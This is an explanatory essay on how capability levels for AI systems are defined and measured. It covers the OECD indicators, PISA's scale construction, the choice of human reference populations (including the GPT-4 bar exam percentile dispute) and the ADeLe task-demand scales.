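The ratings describe what the field as a whole could do, and no single system has this profile. The 3 for creativity comes from AlphaZero, while language models typically reached 2. In problem solving, rule-based planners did better than language models, which the OECD's *From PISA to AI* puts at Level 1 because they were brittle and made things up.

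Every rating is a 2 or a 3, but this is also less informative than it looks. The OECD acknowledges that it results indirectly from how the experts built the scales. They put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained difficult at the upper ones, so systems of the time were bound to fall somewhere in the middle. If a new group built scales from scratch in 2026 and rated that year's best systems, those systems would probably get 2s and 3s too.

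### The language scale, rung by rung

The language scale combines six dimensions: the meaning a system can handle, its forms of input and output (such as text and speech), the number of languages, access to knowledge, reasoning, and learning. The OECD describes the levels roughly as follows.

| Level | Meaning, knowledge and reasoning | Forms and languages | Learning | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
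| 1 | Matches keywords; no knowledge of the world | Text only, one language | Only through rules that people write | Keyword web search |
| 2 | Writes grammatical sentences; knows one body of text; solves basic problems | Two forms; the languages with the most data | Retraining, perhaps with a major redesign | Parsing the grammar of a sentence |
| 3 | Reliably gets the meaning right; knows many bodies of text; some logic and social reasoning | Most forms; a variety of languages, even with modest data | Repeated fine-tuning | Scoring essays, classifying texts |
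| 4 | Interprets context; uses knowledge on the scale of the web to analyse complex subjects | All forms; very diverse languages, including some with little data | Continuous; major new versions need no significant redesign | Dialogue |
| 5 | Captures style, tone and humour; thinks critically with up-to-date knowledge | Any language, picked up on the fly from small datasets | Lifelong, without separate training cycles | Describing videos, structured reasoning |

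A system moves from Level 1 to Level 2 when it can produce sentences rather than just find words. Apple's Siri was at the low end of Level 2 because its knowledge and reasoning were weak. At Level 3, the sentences must be correct in meaning as well as grammar. At Level 4, the system must also work out what a speaker means in a particular situation. At Level 5, it must show humour and critical thinking in real-life settings and keep learning.

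Each level covers several abilities, and real systems don't improve on all of them at once. The best language models of 2024 already had very broad knowledge of the world, which seems to fit Level 4. They also routinely held conversations, the typical Level 4 task. But they reasoned unreliably and couldn't learn while in use. The experts placed them at the threshold between Levels 2 and 3 and then rated them 3. One could argue for 2 or 4 by weighting the abilities differently.

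The learning column also departs from the principle that levels should depend on what a system does. Whether engineers must redesign a model to improve it is a fact about its development, and a user couldn't tell from the model's answers alone.

### What "accurately and consistently" demands

Each level describes what AI systems at that level can do "accurately and consistently", in the OECD's words. The OECD gives no success rate for this phrase, and accuracy is different from consistency. Two translation programs could each get 90% of sentences right, but one might fail on the same tenth of the sentences every time, while the other has a one in ten chance of failing on any sentence. They are equally accurate, but the first is more consistent, so its users can learn which sentences to avoid. The second would translate a given sentence correctly five times in a row only 59% of the time.

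It is also unclear how much of a level's description a system has to meet. In its overview of the ratings, the OECD requires "most aspects" of a level. In its account of the method, however, it says that AI at a given level reproduces all aspects of the capability up to that level, though any specific system may lack some. Language models were rated Level 3 for language under the "most" rule, but a strict "all" rule would probably have put them at Level 2, because they lacked some of the reasoning that Level 3 requires.

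In vision, the experts found a few systems with some Level 4 capabilities but kept the rating at 3 because none was reliable enough. The experts used their own judgment to decide how reliable a system had to be.

The ratings are two years old, and the OECD does not appear to have revised them. It had planned a first update for early 2026. The OECD's 2026 *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still presented the indicators as a beta version and listed keeping them up to date as a priority. In July 2026 the OECD's page for the report still described the first full version as forthcoming. Some ratings are almost certainly too low by now. For example, Level 3 in problem solving covers word problems like those on standardised human tests, and models have since won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But Level 3 also covers social and ethical reasoning, so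 a medal in mathematics isn't enough to determine the rating.

The delay matters because people use the levels for other purposes. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares the indicators with the requirements of occupations, and treats a smaller gap as a sign that AI is more likely to affect the work. If a rating is one level too low, the jobs that depend on that ability will look safer than they are.

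### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its employees a scale with five stages:

1. Chatbots, which converse in ordinary language.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which take actions.
4. Innovators, which help with invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

OpenAI placed itself at the first stage and close to the second.

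The names are easy to remember and match changes that customers notice. A program that books flights is a different product from one that recommends them, even if both use the same model. A company explaining its plans may need nothing more from a scale.

The stages, however, don't fully define where one level ends and the next begins. "Takes actions" has no required success rate, so it covers both a program that books the right flight one time in five and one that never makes a mistake. "Helps with invention" could mean suggesting an experiment or designing a new drug. "Human-level" names a standard but leaves open which humans and which problems.

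OpenAI would have to add tasks, a pass mark and a limit on human help before a tester could apply "agent" as a level. The level would then be a description of reliable performance, much like the OECD's, and "agent" would be its label. These additions would not settle whether a system has to pass through the stages in order.

### How PISA sets its levels

The OECD team hopes to eventually produce what it calls "a PISA for AI". PISA's level descriptions are based on a numerical scale, which the AI indicators lack. The OECD's *Proficiency Scale Construction* (2014), a chapter of the PISA 2012 technical report, explains how the statisticians built the levels for mathematics.

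They first put students and test questions on the same line. A student's position shows ability and a question's position shows difficulty. In the simplest model of this kind, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the distance between the two:

P(correct) = e^(*a* − *d*) / (1 + e^(*a* − *d*))

Here *a* is the student's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty, both measured in logits (logarithms of odds). The student has a 50% chance of answering correctly when *a* equals *d*, and a 73% chance when *a* is one logit higher than *d*.

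Experts examined each question and wrote down the knowledge and skills it requires. The team then sorted the questions by difficulty, as measured by students' answers, matched them with the experts' notes and looked for clusters of skills. The wording for each level comes from the experts. The easiest questions mostly involve finding information in a table or graph, while the hardest take several steps and some creativity.

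That still doesn't show where one level should stop and the next begin. The OECD says there are no natural breaks along the line and that dividing it into levels is "essentially arbitrary". PISA therefore started by deciding what being at a level should mean. A student who has only just reached a level should get at least half the answers right on a test with questions spread evenly across that level.

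This rule ties together the width of the levels and the probability used to place students. Call the width *w*, in logits, and the probability *p*. A student at the bottom of a level answers the easiest questions there correctly with probability *p*. The middle of the level is *w*/2 logits harder, and the student's chance there must be at least 50%. This requires

*p* ≥ e^(*w*/2) / (1 + e^(*w*/2)).

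PISA's levels are about 0.8 logits wide, which gives a minimum of 60% for the chance that a student at the bottom of a level answers its easiest questions correctly. The OECD chose 62% so that it could use one figure for all subjects, since 62% works for levels up to about 0.97 logits wide. A student at the bottom of a PISA level then has a 42% chance on its hardest questions and averages about 52% across the level. A student at the top averages about 70%.

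PISA set up its mathematics scale in 2003 with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. Level 3 runs from 482.4 to 544.7 points and Level 4 from there to 607.0. Each level is 62.3 points wide, so one logit is about 78 points. A student who scores 520 is at Level 3. Under the model, this student has a 95% chance of correctly answering an easy question about finding data in a table of cars (difficulty 327.8), about a 26% chance on a question about planning a climb of Mount Fuji (641.6), and about a 3% chance on a geometry question about a revolving door (840.3).

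### Changing the required probability

If PISA kept the same questions at each level but required an 80% chance of success instead of 62%, every line would move up, although students' scores would stay the same. To have an 80% chance on a question, a student needs to be ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 logits above its difficulty, compared with ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49 for a 62% chance. The lines would therefore move by 0.90 logits, or 70 points, which is more than a whole level.

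| Required probability | How far the lines move, in PISA points | Level of a student who scores 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Down 38 | 4 |
| 62% (PISA's choice) | 0 | 3 |
| 80% | Up 70 | 2 |
| 90% | Up 133 | 1 |
| 95% | Up 191 | Below Level 1 |

The same student, with the same answers, can be at Level 4 or below Level 1, depending on the probability of success used to set the levels. PISA uses more than one. In the PISA 2018 report, the OECD defines a question's difficulty by a 50% chance of success, but often uses 62% when it describes levels, to represent mastery. That report's model also lets questions differ in how sharply they separate stronger students from weaker ones. For a question that separates them weakly, going from 62% to 80% would move the line even further.

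A fair comparison of AI levels with human ones requires the same probability of success for both. Few people would say that a program does something "accurately and consistently" if it succeeds 62% of the time, yet PISA credits students with a level on that basis. If testers hold a machine to 95% and students to 62%, the machine can be well ahead of a student on every question and still be placed at a lower level.

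### What would justify a line

Much of how the lines are drawn is convention. The OECD chose five levels for AI mainly because they are easy to explain to people outside the field, while PISA described six for mathematics. The 62% figure is also a convention, as are the 90th and 99th percentiles, which are round numbers. The 50th percentile is somewhat easier to justify, because a system at that level is as likely as not to be a better choice than a randomly chosen skilled adult.

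Other parts are empirical findings. Students' answers determine which questions are harder, and once a line is set, whether a system is above it is also a matter of fact.

A good reason for putting a line in a particular place would usually come from how people use the level. Suppose a user gains *G* from a correct answer and loses *L* from a wrong one. Using the system without checking its answers is worthwhile on average only if the probability of success is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). The line therefore belongs at 50% if the loss equals the gain, and at 95% if the loss is 19 times the gain. PISA's 62% would suit a user whose loss is about 1.6 times the gain. A firm that wants ideas for slogans and a pharmacy that checks doses need different lines, so a scale for general use should probably include the success rate along with the level, or give levels at several success rates.

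The OECD's *PISA 2025* (2026) treats Level 2 as the minimum that all students should reach by the end of secondary school. In science, students at this level can read evidence, judge simple claims and make decisions based on evidence. About three-quarters of students in OECD countries reach it. One could test the choice of Level 2 by its consequences, following students to see how well those near the line manage as adults. The equivalent test for AI would check whether systems just above a line do acceptably well in real jobs.

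When a line depends on expert judgement, a second group of experts can draw it independently. Exam boards do something similar with the Angoff method. Judges estimate how likely a barely qualified candidate is to answer each question correctly, and the average of their totals becomes the pass mark. If the judges disagree widely, the pass mark is not very reliable.

Several groups of experts working on the OECD's scales had to decide how hard it would be to stop language models from inventing facts. The knowledge scale puts the solution at Level 5, and the language scale also puts critical thinking at Level 5. The metacognition scale puts AI's critical evaluation of its knowledge at Level 3. These abilities are not exactly the same, but the OECD attributes the difference in levels to different views of how hard the problem is, and says that future versions may need to harmonise them. Until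 then, Level 3 in one domain may represent as much progress as Level 5 in another.

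## Which humans the levels are compared with

A percentile cut sets the share of people a system has to beat, but not which people. The rice cooker in the cooking contest scored higher than 95 of a hundred adults who can cook. The same rice might beat 99 of a hundred adults picked at random, some of whom have never boiled rice, and none of a hundred sushi chefs. So "95th percentile" means nothing until someone names the *reference population*, the group of people testers compare the system with.

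### Skilled adults and adults in general

Morris and colleagues compare systems with "skilled adults", a group that is fairly clear for English writing but less clear for programming. Someone who took one programming course ten years ago can perhaps still write a loop, and the more such people a tester counts as skilled, the easier it is for a system to reach the 50th percentile. The comparison group also changes between levels, from an unskilled human at Level 1 to skilled adults at Levels 2 to 4 and all humans at Level 5.

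In a 2026 test protocol from the same laboratory, Burnell and colleagues propose a different comparison group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to an American high-school diploma). They want a wide sample to capture the full range of human ability. They set the educational minimum because real-world tasks draw on knowledge and abilities that people mostly develop by adulthood and sharpen through schooling. They don't specify which country or countries the adults should come from.

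The choice between these groups can change a system's level. Suppose that test scores are normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for adults in general, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8 for skilled adults. A system that scores 1.28 is at the 90th percentile of adults in general. The same score is (1.28 − 1) / 0.8 = 0.35 standard deviations above the skilled mean, which is about the 64th percentile of skilled adults. Under the thresholds in Levels of AGI, the system would be "Expert" compared with adults in general but "Competent" compared with skilled adults.

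| Score | Percentile, adults in general | Level | Percentile, skilled adults | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th | Competent | 11th | Below Competent |
| 1.00 | 84th | Competent | 50th | Competent |
| 1.28 | 90th | Expert | 64th | Competent |
| 2.03 | 98th | Expert | 90th | Expert |
| 2.33 | 99th | Exceptional | 95th | Expert |

The choice of comparison group matters most for rare skills. If only 5% of adults can program at all, any system that produces working code beats the other 95%. It would therefore be rated Expert when compared with all adults, even if it were worse than nearly every programmer.

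### DeepMind's 2026 protocol

A sample of the general population makes more sense for Burnell and colleagues because they mostly want to test abilities that everyone has to some degree. They divide cognition into eight basic faculties and two composites, listed last in the table, that draw on several of the others.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing sights, sounds and text |
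| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge and skills |
| Memory | Keeping track of information over time, and discarding what is out of date |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, suppressing impulses, switching between ideas |
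| Problem solving | Finding solutions to problems in particular domains |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately |

In the protocol, testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. They then give the same tasks to the human sample, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Finally, they work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty, and plot the ten results as a *cognitive profile*.

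The tasks should stay private so that systems can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent third party should check the tasks and the results. Each faculty needs several tasks in different formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores for people and machines. The tasks should also range from easy to very hard for people, since some tasks that people find easy are hard for AI.

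Burnell and colleagues describe three hypothetical systems. A system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real-world settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. A system could score above the protocol's median on every faculty and still fall short of the median skilled adult, the standard for Competent AGI, on many tasks, because the two medians belong to different groups.

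The problem of rare skills also arises within the taxonomy, which places legal, medical and coding knowledge under memory. Most adults with a high-school education know little law, so a system could reach a very high percentile for legal knowledge while knowing less than an ordinary lawyer.

The protocol is still mainly a plan. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are also public, which makes leaked answers likely. They announced the protocol alongside a contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition site, that invited outsiders to design tests for five of the abilities.

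### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known dispute over a reference population concerns GPT-4's score on a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that the model had passed "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". The score was 298 out of 400, half of it from multiple-choice questions and half from essays. OpenAI gave no source for the percentile, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles.

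Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the group of test-takers behind the figure. The nearest match was a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Repeaters score much lower, so beating 90% of a February group is easier than it sounds.

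Martínez then compared the same score with those of other groups. The last column below shows the result of applying the cutoffs from "Levels of AGI" to the whole exam.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | About 90th | About 95th | About 69th | Expert, or just short of it |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th | Competent |
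| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd | Competent |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th | Below Competent |

GPT-4's percentile drops in the last row because that row leaves out candidates who failed. Martínez estimates that about 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 scored higher than 62% of first-time candidates. Subtracting the 31% who failed leaves 31% who passed with a lower score than GPT-4, which is 45% of the 69% who passed. (The paper's abstract gives about 48%, which fits a score of 300 better than 298.) The figures for first-time candidates and for people who passed are estimates, since Martínez had to assume a normal distribution and infer the spread of total scores from the pass rate in New York.

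The researchers who had run the simulated exam rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Part of the disagreement is about the score itself. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, at 75.6% correct against 75.7%, but doubted the essay score because the graders had no official rubric and no training as bar examiners. The multiple-choice score also depended on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the questions right when simply told to answer, and 79.5% when given worked examples and detailed instructions. Among people who passed, those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. Changing the prompt therefore moved the percentile on this half of the exam by 34 points, more than the 26 points from changing the comparison group from the February test-takers to people who had passed.

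The right comparison group depends on the claim. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reports that Martínez favours first-time candidates or, if the claim is about lawyers, people who passed. That seems correct. OpenAI's figure was roughly true of February candidates in Illinois, but few readers would have guessed that "test takers" meant mostly people who had already failed.

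The term "skilled adults" in Levels of AGI is also ambiguous here, since it could mean people with law degrees who sit the exam or only those who pass it. GPT-4 was Competent compared with the first group and below Competent compared with the second.

### How researchers choose and test the people

Thousands of people take bar exams, but most AI researchers have to find their own participants for human baselines, and they often do it badly. A 2025 review by Wei and colleagues found widespread problems with these baselines. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) summarises the problems as small or convenience samples, people and models answering different sets of questions, and results reported without any measure of uncertainty. The samples often consist of graduate students, collaborators or online workers, because they are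 easy to recruit.

Recent work still has some of these problems. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, used three human groups: high-school students, PhD students and IT engineers. Separating them is useful because readers can pick the comparison that suits their question. But each group had only 12 people, so each person accounts for more than eight percentile points. The chance that 12 randomly chosen people include nobody from the top 10% of their population is 0.9^12, or 28%.

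A large sample doesn't help if people and models take different tests. *CogBattery* (2026) compares 54 models with people on 13 types of psychological experiment. The models worked from text versions that no humans took, so a gap between people and models may come from the change of format as well as from a real difference, as the researchers acknowledge. Of the 104 statistical intervals that pointed to a clear effect when the researchers treated the human averages as exact, 95 still did when they allowed for chance in who ended up in the human samples.

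Comparisons with experts usually include too few of them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models plan machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, paid them to study the field beforehand, and gave people and models the same computing budget. This is a careful comparison by the standards of the field. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the baseline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat this baseline, reaching comparable scores with less than half the computing.

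Taking the best attempt makes the baseline harder to beat, but how much harder depends on how many people tried. On average, the best of *n* randomly chosen experts ranks above *n*/(*n* + 1) of the expert population, which is the 67th percentile for two experts and the 75th for three. So "better than our experts" on a TasteVal task means something like better than two-thirds or three-quarters of experts of that kind, not better than all of them. Jaffe and Sherburn give a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37 for Opus 5.5's advantage of 2.3 times, but they got it by resampling the tasks and the runs, apparently with the best human attempts held fixed, and other experts might have produced a different baseline.

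Readers can only make such corrections if researchers publish the details. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, developers should report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, what resources they had and any differences between the human test and the AI test. OpenAI's bar exam claim would have failed on most of these points.

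### Certifying the top levels

Even a random sample can miss the best people. A sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including nobody from the top 1%, in which case a system can beat everyone in the sample without facing anyone of the standard that Level 4 requires. Testers need 299 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one person from the top 1%.

A sample of 100 randomly chosen people is too small to distinguish Expert from Exceptional reliably. A system whose true position is the 97th percentile is Expert, but it will beat at least 99 of the 100 people about 19% of the time, and a tester who relies on that sample will then call it Exceptional. The sample is much more reliable near the median. Sampling error there is about five percentile points, so a system that beats 60 of the 100 people is very probably in the upper half.

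Errors in the other direction become more likely when a system has to reach the threshold on several faculties. A system that is truly at the 99.5th percentile on all ten has a 91% chance, on any one of them, of beating at least 99 of 100 people tested. If the errors were independent, its chance of doing so on all ten would be 0.91^10, or about 39%. They wouldn't be fully independent, because the same people take all the tests, but a system that should qualify could easily fall short by chance.

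Burnell and colleagues say that no practical sample of people is likely to capture the full scope of human ability, so a profile at the 99th percentile would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions from it. They consider requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They list poor tasks, tests that miss the intended ability and random variation in a system's answers as the main sources of uncertainty, but the size of the human sample is another.

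The sampling problem is worse for skilled adults, because there may be no list of them to sample from, and the best are often too busy or too expensive to spend days on a test. A tester could probably certify a system as Competent on most tasks with a few hundred willing participants, but would need far more to certify it as Exceptional.

### Tools, and people who change

The comparison also depends on which tools the people may use. Burnell and colleagues want people to have the same tools as the AI system, but recognize that tools can spoil a test. For example, if a system may search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory.

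It is hard to give people and models the same tools in any case. People take the bar exam without books, but Martínez argues that GPT-4 in effect took it with the books open, because its training had stored so much text in the model. Cutting off its internet access wouldn't have removed that text.

The hardest tool to set a rule for is AI itself. *AwarenessBench* let people use calculators and translation software but banned AI tools and search engines. Jaffe and Sherburn gave people and models the same AI coder, which wrote and ran the experiments, but allowed the people no AI help in designing them or interpreting the results. Both rules isolate what a person can do alone, which is what a comparison of abilities needs. A company deciding whether to hand work over to an AI system needs to compare it with employees using their usual tools, which already include AI.

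The comparison becomes less meaningful if people may use the system being tested, because they could match it by copying its answers or beat it by improving on them. Genewein and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which people could in principle reach superintelligent performance on any task by building a superintelligence and asking it.

They also worry more generally that human performance is "a moving target", since better technology and education make people more capable. Falling PISA scores would have raised a program's percentile, and AI assistants could lower it. If assistants raised every adult's score by half a standard deviation and testers let people use them, a system that scores 1.28 standard deviations above the original adult mean would fall from the 90th percentile to the 78th, and from Expert to Competent. If reliance on AI instead made people worse at working alone,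 then on tests that ban AI, systems would gain levels without improving.

Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and cultural artefacts of 2010. The date prevents the experts from building a superintelligence first. They also considered calling a system superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference, but rejected this partly because people could keep improving with AI's help and so raise the standard. They don't apply the 2010 date to AGI, which they place at roughly the level of today's median human.

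A standard tied to human performance on a particular date does not change, but testers can only approximate a past one, because taking away participants' AI tools does not undo the years they have spent learning with them. It would be easier to test a large group now, under recorded conditions, and keep the results as the standard for later systems.

### Whether any fixed group will do

One could argue that it doesn't matter much which group of people is chosen, as long as the group is stated and stays the same. Units of measurement often begin this way. Romero and colleagues observe that the average foot size of the world's population could be used as a unit to measure people's feet, and other objects too, without circularity. They would use the whole world population as the reference for AI.

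The reply is right about comparing systems on a single test. A system with a higher score can't have a lower percentile, whichever group the testers choose. But the group has to include people near the systems' level, because percentiles can't separate systems that all beat, or all lose to, everyone in the group.

Comparisons between abilities are less safe. For example, a system might score 1.0 on knowledge and 0.8 on reasoning, measured in standard deviations above the average adult. That puts it at the 84th percentile of adults for knowledge and the 79th for reasoning. If university graduates average 0.7 on knowledge and 0.2 on reasoning, with the same spread, the system is at the 62nd percentile of graduates for knowledge and the 73rd for reasoning, so knowledge is now its weaker ability. A cognitive profile therefore describes a system's strengths relative to a particular group, and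 a developer who used it to decide what to improve might choose differently with another group.

A label can also mislead people when the tester names the comparison group and reports the percentile honestly. "Expert" suggests someone whom others would consult, but the top tenth of high-school graduates may include few people whom others would consult on a question of law. Publishing the underlying score helps because others can then work out the percentile for the group they care about. Martínez could correct the bar exam claim only because the score of 298 was public.

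## Levels set by the difficulty of tasks

A percentile depends on who else took the test. Researchers can avoid this by rating the tasks by difficulty first and then finding the hardest ones a system can do. In the cooking contest, the organisers would rate the difficulty of every dish before anyone cooked, perhaps putting a fried egg at level 1 and a soufflé at level 4. A contestant who gets about half of the level 4 dishes right is then at level 4, regardless of who else enters.

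PISA estimates a question's difficulty from students' answers. A *demand level* is how much of a given ability a task requires, and raters assign it without looking at anyone's answers.

### Rating the tasks

The most developed scales of this kind are called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues built them because average scores are little help in predicting whether a model will answer a particular question correctly (*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, 2025). A model that gets 79.8% on a mathematics competition may still fail an easy question and solve a hard one.

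ADeLe has 18 rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are *atypicality*, which is how unlikely the task is to have appeared in books, tests or online, and *volume*, which grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Each rubric describes levels from 0, where the task doesn't require the ability, to "5+", with three example questions per level. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The puzzle may be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

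Having people rate thousands of questions on 18 scales would be very expensive, so Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing about 290,000 ratings. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and settled their differences. Agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect, so GPT-4o applied the rubrics much as people do. But only test results can show whether a question at level 4 is really harder than one at level 3.

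### Reading an ability from a success curve

To find a model's ability on one scale, such as knowledge of the natural sciences, Zhou and colleagues go through these steps:

1. Run the model on all the questions.
2. At each level of the chosen scale, keep only the questions that have no higher demand on any other scale. A physics question that mainly tests logic drops out.
3. Work out the share of the remaining questions that the model answers correctly at each level.
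4. Fit an S-shaped *success curve* through these shares.
5. Find the level at which the curve passes through 50%. That level is the model's ability.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, who build on ADeLe, give the standard formula for such a curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the ability, *b* is the demand of the question and *a* is the steepness of the curve. Setting *a* = 1 gives PISA's simplest formula.

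Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences. If the steepness were 1, it would have a 79% chance of answering a level 3 question correctly and a 33% chance for a level 5 question. A model with an ability of 4.3 therefore can't be relied on to answer every question up to level 4.

Its average score on the natural science questions was 62%. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times each would lower the average to below 40% but wouldn't change the success rate at each level or the ability. Adding stronger or weaker models to the study wouldn't change the ability either.

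Abilities and demands can then be compared directly. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the task demands 4.

The curves are least certain at level 5 and above, where ADeLe has few questions. Some models still do well there, so their curves never fall to 50% within the range of the questions. To make the curves fall eventually, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and give it half of the total weight in the fit. An ability of 5.5 or 6 therefore depends partly on that artificial point.

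Success curves also assume that more of the ability always helps, which is reasonable for knowledge but not for a tendency such as caution. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, and a system can miss it by being too cautious or too reckless. For such traits they replace the S-shaped curve with one that rises and then falls, so there is no "hardest task" from which to read a level.

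### What ADeLe found and predicted

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, from small early ones to OpenAI's o1. Overall scores ranged from 10% to 84%. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason step by step did better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. More surprisingly, they also did better at modelling other minds, although that result rests on only about 300 questions.

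They then tried to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. For each model, they trained a simple program on the question's 18 demand levels and a figure for how hard it is to guess the answer. They compared this program with a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions and with a program that used a numerical summary of the words. Each score below is the chance that a predictor rates a question the model got right as more likely to be answered correctly than one it got wrong. Random predictions would score 0.5.

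| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Fine-tuned language model | Word summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, predictions from the demand levels were no better than the fine-tuned model's, though training took four seconds instead of 300 hours. They were better on unfamiliar material, where a user most needs a prediction. This is good evidence that the ratings measure something real about difficulty.

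The prediction result is weaker evidence for the abilities read from the curves, because the predictor learned directly from the demand levels and each model's successes and failures, without using those abilities. Six of the scales predicted about as well as the full set, so the result doesn't show that 18 separate abilities are needed.

The predictions also got worse for stronger models. On new benchmarks, the score was 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1, partly because too few questions were hard enough to make o1 fail. The problem would probably be greater for the models of 2026. Zhou and colleagues suggest re-rating every question now at 5+ on a new rubric that runs from 5 to 10+. This would keep the meaning of the lower levels, which rewriting the whole scale might change.

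### Tying the levels to the world population

As with the OECD's domains, the same level on two ADeLe scales may not be equally hard to reach. Romero and colleagues try to make the scales comparable by asking what share of the world's population could answer a question at each level. If that share is *p*, the level is

L = −log_*B*(*p*)

Success becomes *B* times rarer with each level, where *B* is the base of the scale. ADeLe originally used a base of 10 for every scale as a rule of thumb. With that base, a question that one person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3, because 10³ is 1,000.

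When Romero and colleagues fitted a base to each ability separately, the bases were very different. The third column below shows the level at which the same one-in-1,000 question would fall for each ability. The last two columns show how many people could answer a level 3 question, calculated first from the base alone and then from the whole fitted line. The two figures can differ because the fitted lines don't all start from the same difficulty at level 0.

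| Ability | Base | Level of a one-in-1,000 question | Level 3, base alone | Level 3, whole line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 10 | 3.0 | 1 in 1,000 | Not fitted |
| Volume | 32 | 2.0 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 2,800 |
| Attention | 17 | 2.4 | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 4.2 | 1 in 133 | 1 in 270 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 14.7 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 13 |

A lower level on one scale can be rarer among people than a higher level on another. Using the bases alone, about one person in 680 reaches level 4 in knowledge, while about one in 33,000 reaches level 3 in volume. With the whole fitted lines the gap is much smaller, about one in 1,400 against one in 2,800, but the order is the same. A chart of the raw levels would therefore make a system at level 4 for knowledge and level 3 for volume look stronger in knowledge, when by human standards it is stronger in volume.

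Comprehension is the extreme case, with a highest numbered level of only 5. Between one person in ten and one in 33 could answer a question at that level, so a system with the top score in comprehension has shown much less ability than one with the top score in attention.

Romero and colleagues consider the knowledge scale well calibrated and see no need to change its base. That seems generous, because level 5 means one person in 100,000 with a base of 10 but one in about 3,500 with a base of 5.1.

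Each line is also fitted to at most five points, one for each level, and some fit badly. The line for modelling other minds slopes the wrong way, so higher-level questions appear easier, probably because there were so few questions at levels 3 and 4.

### Population estimates from language models

Nobody has given these questions to a sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues started from real results on tests such as PISA and asked five language models to adjust them for the world population. For example, 19% of 15-year-olds correctly answered a PISA question about a man's walking speed. The researchers gave each model the question, the success rate and a description of the students, and asked what percentage of all humans would get it right, allowing for age, schooling, health and forgetting.

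The models may have made up their answers, so Romero and colleagues tested them on problems with known answers. They gave each model the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger test-takers, and asked it to estimate the rate for everyone who took the test. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, and 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international test of schoolchildren in mathematics and science.

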